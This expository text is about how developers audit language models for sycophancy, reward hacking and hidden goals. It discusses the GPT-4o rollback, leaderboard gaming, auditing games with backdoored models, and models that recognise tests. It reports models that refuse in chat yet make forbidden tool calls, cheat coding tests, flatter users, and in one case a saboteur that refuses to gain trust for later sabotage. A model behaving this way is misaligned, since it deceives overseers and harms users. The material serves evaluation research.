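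Suppose one rated prompt in 1,000 resembles the flawed code, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22% of those prompts and to no others. A set of 10,000 ratings would then contain about two misaligned answers, which raters may or may not flag. But a tester who wrote only 20 prompts resembling that code would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Once someone knows what triggers the behaviour, a few well-chosen prompts reveal more about it than thousands of ordinary ratings. The training data is a sensible place to look for triggers, but outsiders seldom have access to it.

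### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Models can also behave differently in chat and with tools even if nobody has deliberately trained them on bad examples. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools that could, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. The last column of the table covers only requests the model had refused in chat.

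| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 refused almost equally often in chat, so rating their chat refusals would barely have distinguished them. With tools, Qwen3 was more than twice as likely as Llama 3.1 to carry out a request it had refused in chat. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it seems, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

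Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the requests with tools named the tools to use, while the chat versions didn't mention them. The rate also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Adding safety reminders to it cut the rate from 25% under neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

A model may refuse a request and still carry it out in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly with prompts designed to get round their safety training. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the models had instructions to check that each action was authorised. A rater who read only the final message would have approved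 of the refusal.

Safety training on agent tasks may last better than these results suggest. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools in which the user's request was legitimate but the work carried risks. The researchers gave the models additional safety training, then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gains remained. This is encouraging for developers who evaluate and train agents directly, but it doesn't establish that good behaviour learned from chat ratings carries over to agents.

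### Why people rarely rate every step

Rating agents directly is much more work than rating chat answers. An agent may take 200 steps to repair a program. At one minute per step, a person would need more than three hours to judge a single run, enough time to rate about 200 short chat answers. The steps are also hard to judge in isolation. Deleting a folder may be disastrous unless the agent made a copy 80 steps earlier, so the rater has to remember or reconstruct what came before. Checking whether the finished program passes its tests takes much less work, but the models in the reward-hacking experiments learned to cheat that kind of reward.

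Rating a sample of an agent's steps saves time but misses isolated actions. If one step in 1,000 exceeds the agent's permissions, about 18% of 200-step runs contain at least one such step. If a run contains exactly one, a person who checks ten of the 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of looking at it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents acted beyond their authorised scope. A single such action can do serious damage even if every other step in the run would have been rated well.

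## When does an audit reward the behaviour it should catch?

Collecting ratings in more situations doesn't help if the raters are answering the wrong question. Suppose training has taught a model to win approval, and its developers then audit it by asking people which answers they like. The model does well in the audit because it has learned the wrong goal, and a model that corrected its users more often might do worse.

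In an invented example, 20% of a company's candidate models seek approval. A user trial passes 90% of the models with the intended goal and 95% of the approval-seeking ones. Among the models that pass, the approval-seeking share is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

After the trial, the company is slightly more likely to release an approval-seeking model than if it had picked a candidate at random. With a test written to provoke flattery, 90% of the models with the intended goal might pass but only 30% of the approval-seeking ones, and the approval-seeking share of the models that pass would then fall to about 8%.

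A trial with real users can still catch answers that the reward model overrated, but users won't report a fault that they enjoy.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest public example. The main sources are OpenAI's brief first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its longer account of 2 May. OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model separately before combining them in an update. This update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

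OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old reward scores an agreeing answer 1 point below a correcting one, and two changes each raise the agreeing answer's score by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the correcting answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the agreeing answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to favour agreement.

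OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
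| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | OpenAI had none in its release process | None |

Thumbs clicks counted both in training and in the A/B test that checked its outcome. An A/B test gives a new version to some users, leaves others with the old one, and compares the results. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and it had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. But their work had not yet produced a test that a new version had to pass.

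The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it released the update. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought its biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. But the testers' evidence was vague. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. A company that held back every update over such remarks would release very little. It would have been better to find out what the testers had noticed, for example by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plan and comparing their advice.

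The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why users approved first and complained later

User feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI was monitoring feedback over the weekend when it decided something was wrong, and its first statement thanked everyone who had "spoken up". OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test or the complaints, so we can't tell whether the same people changed their minds or different people were responding.

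Complaints can contain information that the A/B measures leave out. A click records that someone liked an answer, but a user who writes a complaint can explain that the model praises every idea. Written complaints are also easier to notice after a full release. Suppose one user in 5,000 complains clearly about flattery. A trial with 10,000 users would produce two such complaints, which are easy to overlook. The same rate would produce 100,000 among the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI, used ChatGPT each week, even if average approval were identical in both groups.

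Users may also have needed time to notice the flattery. A user may welcome praise for one plan but has reason to doubt it after getting the same praise for three contradictory plans. OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is a reason to run longer trials in which users can explain their answers, though such trials may miss subtler flattery. People complained about this update within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that only left out the weakest point in each plan might have drawn few complaints.

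### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check models more thoroughly against its published rules. For some updates, it planned an early trial with volunteers.

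The sycophancy tests and the power to block a release address the problem most directly. The volunteer trial helps only if the company asks about more than satisfaction, and volunteers may like the product more than most users do. OpenAI also planned to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. That could reduce the reward for flattery that people tire of, but not for answers that leave them with lasting false beliefs. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs data.

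The evidence that thumbs data caused the sycophancy is weaker than the evidence that the audit failed. To test the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward, and then without each of the other changes. Its statements report no such comparison. But the A/B test would have had the same weakness even if the flattery had come from another source, such as the memory feature, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model had become better at being liked. Users may also have approved of the update partly because it had improved the model in other ways.

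### Choosing the best of ten candidates

A company can select a flattering model without training any model on ratings. Suppose it has ten candidates and gives each a score equal to quality plus flattery:

score = Q + F

Quality and flattery vary independently between candidates, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company releases the candidate with the highest score.

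The standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is expected to be about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above the mean. Quality and flattery vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, and the winner is expected to be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in both.

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected lead in quality and in flattery | Chance that the winner flatters more than average |
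|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 each | 67% |
| 10 | 1.09 each | 91% |
| 27 | 1.41 each | 96% |
| 100 | 1.77 each | 99% |

A second test with the same score won't separate quality from flattery. The winner's flattery is a lasting feature of the model, so the model will again score about 2.18, and the company may take the repeated result as confirmation. A score of 2.18 could come from quality of 2 and flattery of 0.18, or the reverse.

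A separate measure of flattery would help a great deal. If the company could measure flattery perfectly and subtract it from the score, the winner would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above average in quality and have only average flattery. Even without one, selecting by the combined score picks better models than choosing at random, and the harm depends on how much flattery varies. If its standard deviation were half that of quality, the winner would on average gain 1.38 points of quality and only 0.34 of flattery. When all the candidates flatter about equally, this kind of selection does little harm, although it won't make them flatter less.

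### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million votes, mainly from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies could enter many unreleased versions under anonymous names, see the scores, and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

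To see how much a company could gain by chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. On the Elo scale, a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of its votes against the other. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

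In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary chance. That is correct, but a company that may publish either score can still choose the higher one. LMArena's better argument is that the benefit is small and temporary. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as visitors cast new votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a much larger gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how different the researchers assumed the versions were.

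New votes can remove the effect of luck on a selected candidate's score, but not the effect of flattery. Suppose we add luck to the selection example, so that the score is quality plus flattery plus luck, all equally variable. The highest-scoring of ten candidates then scores 2.67 on average, with 0.89 from each source. With fresh votes, the luck disappears and that candidate's expected score falls to 1.78, half of which is still flattery.

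LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain in score must come from substantial improvements in the model. This is true only if voters reward only quality, and LMArena's experience with Llama 4 suggests that they don't. In April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version gave longer, more engaging answers than the model Meta had released publicly, and it wrote in an expressive, emoji-filled style that the public model lacked.

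LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site, where, AI News reports, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had labelled its entry experimental and described it as optimised for conversation. The site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

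Visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, so its high score was not mainly luck. Collecting more votes would not have settled the matter. The votes became misleading when people treated them as a rating of a different model or as a general measure of quality. Neither ranking shows which version was more accurate. An engaging style is not the same as flattery, and some of the experimental version's longer answers may have been more useful.

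A company can also improve its ranking by training on the site's data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from the site. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark and the site's ranking, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

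### Correcting votes for style

Leaderboard operators can try to remove the effect of style from the votes, as Chatbot Arena does with an option called style control. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

Here θ is each model's strength and s measures a visible feature of an answer, such as its length or number of headings. The operators estimate γ, the effect of that feature, from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and the formula attributes three-quarters of its lead (in log-odds) to length and formatting. Without that advantage, A's expected share of the votes would be about 53%.

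The correction works for features that software can count. Flattery is harder to correct for, because identifying excessive praise requires judging whether the idea deserves it. Corrections can also remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they include important details, the formula may attribute some of their quality to length.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a simpler correction for health tests that award points for meeting written criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and its score fell further, from 57.2 to 51.8. The adjustment reduces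 the reward for padding, but it deducts just as much for a necessary warning of the same length.

LMArena's September 2025 policy allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. It marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules limit the effect of lucky scores and make it harder to enter one model and release another. Companies may still test several versions in advance, and a company that tunes its public model for votes can keep the benefit.

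### Sycophancy tests in 2026

Anthropic tests for sycophancy separately from user approval. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour and a section on sycophancy in response to user-provided prompts. Anthropic also released Petri, a tool that lets others run such audits. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026) reports that the 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

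Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The second measure matters because a model could get an excellent sycophancy score by criticising everything. For example, a test that includes only hopeless business plans can't distinguish a model that judges plans well from one that objects to all of them.

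Improvements in a company's own tests may not reflect the wider trend. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports on a Stanford study of weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. One company's recent models can improve even while models in general become more agreeable over several years. The company's results and the study's may also differ because their tests count different things as sycophancy.

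OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, which are related to sycophancy but distinct from it. The card also describes a good use of complaints. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether Astra repeated that error or made any other. Users help find difficult cases, but the new model isn't rewarded for pleasing them. The method still requires a user to notice the original error, so the test leaves out convincing mistakes that nobody flagged.

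### Is the grader independent of the reward?

A sycophancy test can repeat the problem of the A/B test if its grader also supplied the training reward. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of conversations, half the time with open praise and half the time by leaving out objections. The grader detects only the praise, so it measures a rate of 10%. The developers then use the same grader in training, and open praise falls to 1%. If omissions rise to 14%, because they still please users and the grader doesn't penalise them, the true rate is 15%. Flattery has fallen by 25%, but the grader measures a 90% reduction.

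New prompts alone do not prevent an audit from rewarding the behaviour it should catch. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after training had finished, including one that examines what an agent does after a second model blocks its action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra could not have learned responses to these specific cases, because they played no part in training. But a developer can write new cases and still judge them by the criteria that shaped the reward, including any blind spots in those criteria.

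Model graders need the same scrutiny as human raters, since even criteria for supportiveness can reward undue agreement. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. How much weight such a result deserves depends on whether the same judge or criteria also helped to train the model, and whether the company used the audit to choose between versions. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions favours any behaviour the audit wrongly scores as good, even if the score is never part of the training reward.

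An outside group can reduce this risk by writing its own cases and having people with the relevant knowledge grade some of the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But outside testing of one risk does not show that another was tested independently, and a good result on cybersecurity is little evidence about flattery.

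### When the model recognises the audit

An independent grader can still be misled if the model behaves differently during a test. Graders in a sycophancy test welcome correction, so an approval-seeking model that recognises the test has an incentive to be as candid as a model with the intended goal.

Anthropic has found that its recent models often recognise tests. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed suspicion of being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that the effects on behaviour were only modest. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 expressed such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

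*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more detailed figures. During its behavioural audit, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

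Recognising a test could make a model more careful, but it could also lead the model to play along with an artificial story, or to take a risk because it thinks nobody can be hurt. These figures therefore do not mean that Mythos 5.2 hid bad behaviour in 43% of cases. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes behaviour, or in which direction. For a sycophancy audit, researchers could put the same mistaken claim in an obvious test and in a conversation closely resembling ordinary use, then compare how often the model corrects it.

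## What evidence can separate goals that ratings cannot?

A test result helps separate two goals only if it is more likely under one than under the other. At the invented company, 20% of candidate models sought approval. These models failed a test written to provoke flattery 70% of the time, while the others failed it 10% of the time. Approval-seeking models therefore made up about 8% of the models that passed and 64% of those that failed. If a result were equally likely under both goals, the share would stay at 20%, however often the company repeated the test.

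A useful test needs a situation in which the goals would lead to different behaviour. It also needs a score that training did not teach the model to raise, or models with either goal may pass.

### Changing one detail about the user

Paired prompts are identical except for one detail, such as the user's opinion or expertise. A tester sends them in separate conversations, many times each, and compares the answers. Here is an invented pair:

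- "A report says that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect. I think the report is right. Is it right?"
- "A report says that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect. I think the report is wrong. Is it right?"

Suppose a report misinterprets a p-value of 0.03 from a drug study, which means that if the drug had no effect, results at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time. A tester can ask a model whether the report is right, using two prompts. In the first, the user says "I'm new to statistics" and that they think the report is right. The second leaves out that opinion. A model with the intended goal would answer "no" to both prompts, while a model that seeks approval would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model with a habit of agreeing would give the same answers as one that seeks approval, so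 the tester can also add "please be blunt if I'm mistaken" to the first prompt, which should change the answer only if the model seeks approval. To test for deference to expertise, the tester can keep the mistaken opinion and change "I'm new to statistics" to "I teach statistics".

One pair of prompts is weak evidence because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a tester asks each of 100 questions twice, once with the user's mistaken opinion and once with no opinion. The model gets 40 questions wrong with the opinion and 15 wrong without it. Ten are wrong both ways, so 30 are wrong only with the opinion and five only without it. If the opinion had no effect, a split of at least 30 to 5 in that direction would occur about once in 90,000 tests.

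Changing an answer can be reasonable when the user provides relevant information, such as an oncologist mentioning that a hospital has stopped using a drug. Testers therefore need to ask questions whose answers don't depend on the user's word, and to score the substance of the model's answers. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found a scoring problem in a well-known sycophancy test that asks "Are you sure?" after an answer. The scorer detected apologies but not whether the model had changed its answer, so it could mistake a polite model that kept the right answer for a sycophantic one. They added a second grader to address this.

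The same method works for details about people other than the user. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to have biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They measured how often each model chose the biased answer on questions with the relevant detail and on matching questions without it. The matching questions are necessary because a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis would also score highly on the questions with the detail.

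The hardest part may be guessing which detail to change. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Two prompts that differed only in the user's employer would expose this, but an automated investigator that could only chat with the models rarely found it. The researchers then gave the investigator a tool that makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to vary. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

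### Planting errors to test the raters

Good ratings are evidence of correct answers only if raters would have noticed wrong ones. A company can check this by inserting errors into copies of expert-confirmed answers and showing raters each copy beside its original. The share of votes for the original is the detection rate for that kind of error. Hosking and colleagues used a simple version of this check when they included texts that answered the wrong prompt to see whether crowdworkers were paying attention.

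If raters judge single answers, the company also needs to measure false alarms. In an invented trial, raters flag 40 of 100 answers with planted errors and 10 of 100 correct answers. They also flag 16% of a model's ordinary answers. If a share e of those answers contains errors, then

0.16 = 0.4e + 0.1(1 − e)

so e is 20%, which is higher than the share that the raters flagged.

This estimate depends heavily on whether the planted errors are as hard to notice as the model's own. If raters catch only 20% of the model's natural errors, the same calculation gives e = 60%. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant, but the model's own errors may be plausible mistakes of judgement. It is therefore best to plant mistakes that the model has made and experts have found, although this leaves out the mistakes that experts miss. The company also has to repeat the measurement for each new model, since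 training can make errors more convincing.

Raters must not be able to recognise planted errors by anything except the errors themselves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions for a test in which GPT-6 Astra took the rater's place. Astra could examine clinical prediction models, some with planted flaws, only by sending them inputs through a calculator. The researchers added the flaws inside the calculator, removed revealing details from its error messages, and checked that flawed models and their clean versions returned answers in the same form. Without these precautions, Astra might have identified a flawed model from an unusual error message. Human raters could take a similar shortcut if, for example, the person who planted the errors wrote in a different style from the model.

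### Keeping an outcome out of training and selection

A held-out outcome is a result that developers measure but don't use for training or for choosing between versions of a model, such as whether a program works on new inputs or whether a later examination confirms a diagnosis. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this method for programming. The model can see some of the tests, so it can either solve the problem or cheat by writing the expected outputs into the code. The researchers also run tests that the model can't see.

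Suppose the task is to write a program that doubles any number, and the visible tests use 2 and 3. A program that contains only the answers 4 and 6 passes both, but fails a hidden test that uses 7. Failing hidden tests doesn't by itself prove that the model cheated, because an honest attempt can contain a bug. So the researchers had GPT-4 classify whether programs were cheating, and used the hidden tests to measure whether they worked.

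A held-out measure loses its value once developers select on it. Suppose a model with a divergent goal has a 10% chance of passing a hidden test. If a company keeps retraining the model until a version passes, but never removes the divergent goal, it has a 65% chance of getting a pass within ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Writing new questions for each attempt would not change this figure. Another group could keep the results secret until the company has chosen a version, but if that version fails, the company needs to find out why before it tries again. Hindsight ratings have the same problem, because an outcome used as the training reward is no longer held out.

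Many kinds of advice have no suitable outcome to measure. A test can show whether a program doubles 7, but people can disagree about whether ending a friendship was a good result. A company may also choose an outcome because it is easy to count, such as whether a patient attends a follow-up appointment, and miss the harm it cares about.

### Looking for a goal nobody has guessed

Paired prompts and held-out outcomes work best when the tester already suspects a particular goal. Training data and a model's internal activity can suggest one that the tester hadn't considered. Marks and colleagues tested both sources in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this aim. In what they called an auditing game, four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim.

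Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, the teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and analysis of training data. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed. This makes sense because the model learned its aim from training that included artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. An investigator who noticed chocolate in an unsuitable recipe could search the data and find a document that explained it.

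In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone can study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then used direct preference optimisation to favour answers that exploited the biases. Five of the biases appeared in the documents but not in this second stage, and the finished model exploited those five as well. A model that had learned only a set of separate habits would not be expected to do this, so the result is better evidence of a general aim than good performance on the practised biases would be. A model trained to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in the same way.

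At first, an automated questioner could get the replica to admit what it was doing. After further training taught the replica to conceal its aim, admissions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner knew the aim. Two indirect methods also stopped working. One made the model write as a user, and the other had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In the original game, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

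The researchers still found a clue in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features, and found one feature that became active when the model exploited several biases, such as adding country populations or film recommendations to its answers. It responded to the documents describing the biases, but also to chemistry terms and other technical material. Nobody has played the game with the replica, so it is unclear whether investigators who didn't know the answer would have recognised the feature's significance.

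Training data is likely to be less helpful when a model learns its goal from human votes. The documents in the game described the biases in plain language, whereas a million votes that slightly favour flattery contain no document that mentions it. An investigator would have to detect that preference statistically, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals and formatting. Probing internal activity can also give poor results, as it did on the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

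### How automated auditors compare

People can play an auditing game only once before they know the answer, so researchers have built language-model agents to take their place. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that such an agent, with chat, data search and interpretability tools, won the original game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, so it was not a fully held-out test.

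AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 investigator made up to ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the investigator's average success with different tools across all the models.

| Tools available besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
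| A helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of general automated audits | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity intended to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The helpers were second language models that wrote many different prompts. Without these helpers, the same three techniques worked no better than chat, partly because the investigator seldom used the techniques well. The honesty tool did harm because it caused models to generate false confessions of faults, and the investigator followed them as leads.

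Two differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability and data search were essential. AuditBench gave its investigator no tool for searching the training data, and the interpretability team in the original game had used a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about biases, which auditors of a new model may not have. Success also depended on how a model acquired its behaviour. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of AuditBench models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

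The results of an automated audit can also depend on what information the auditor receives. Slater and colleagues used Petri, in which one model invents a situation, the tested model responds and other models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received transcripts from a related benchmark. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only a short summary of the benchmark, which probably helped it invent tempting tasks. A low score can therefore mean either that the tested model is well behaved or that the auditor never created a situation in which that model would cheat.

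### Are planted goals too easy to find?

Auditing games need a known answer, so researchers have to train the goal into a model themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, acknowledge that this training may leave a small, recognisable change inside the model, while a goal learned throughout ordinary training could be more diffuse.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on 61 models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. The study used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The methods still produced large differences in how easily tools could detect the quirk from internal activity. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were built into the model's original preference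 training, which is closer to how a model might acquire a goal by accident. Quirks learned by imitating another model were even harder to detect. The models had only about 1 billion parameters, so the size of these differences may not carry over to larger models.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, because crude training damages the model. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases. Among models with a racial bias, the bias showed more in the internal activity and written reasoning of those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. But among models with a gender bias, the bias showed less in the internal activity of those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Success on planted goals therefore can't be discounted by a fixed amount. An auditing method that fails on fairly obvious planted goals deserves little trust on natural ones,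 while success should count for more if it holds across several ways of planting goals.

### When a model suspects a test

Paired prompts and simulated tasks both provide weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained several models to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one simulated conversation, an employee demanded that a model release another AI system without permission. The model considered in its written reasoning whether this was a test, and noted that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then checked the employee's claimed authority, found no record of it, and refused. The refusal alone would have made the model look trustworthy.

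Researchers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied an automated auditor with system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real products. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. Recognising an audit may have had little effect on whether models cheated, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

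Slater and colleagues obtained a different result when they gave auditors one real codebase. In the two pairings of auditor and tested model where cheating had been common, realism ratings rose and average cheating scores fell, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. If the models had been hiding their cheating because they recognised tests, more realistic tests should have revealed more cheating. But the codebase also changed which tasks the auditors invented, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of realism.

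Outcomes from ordinary use avoid the problem because there is no test for the model to detect. For example, a company could count how often programs written by its model fail after users install them. But the company would learn of the harm only after it happened, so these counts can supplement tests before release but not replace them.

### Where people are still needed

Software can run thousands of paired prompts, but a person has to decide whether a changed answer is a fault or a reasonable response to new information. Planting errors requires experts who know which mistakes are plausible and can confirm that the reference answers are correct. For held-out outcomes, people have to choose which result matters, and someone with authority has to stop developers from using it to choose between models. People who study training data and internal activity have to turn a vague clue, such as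 a feature that responds to both film recommendations and chemistry, into a hypothesis that another test could disprove.

Treutlein and colleagues measured what a person added to an automated audit. They ran Petri on three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does similar work before Anthropic releases models then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

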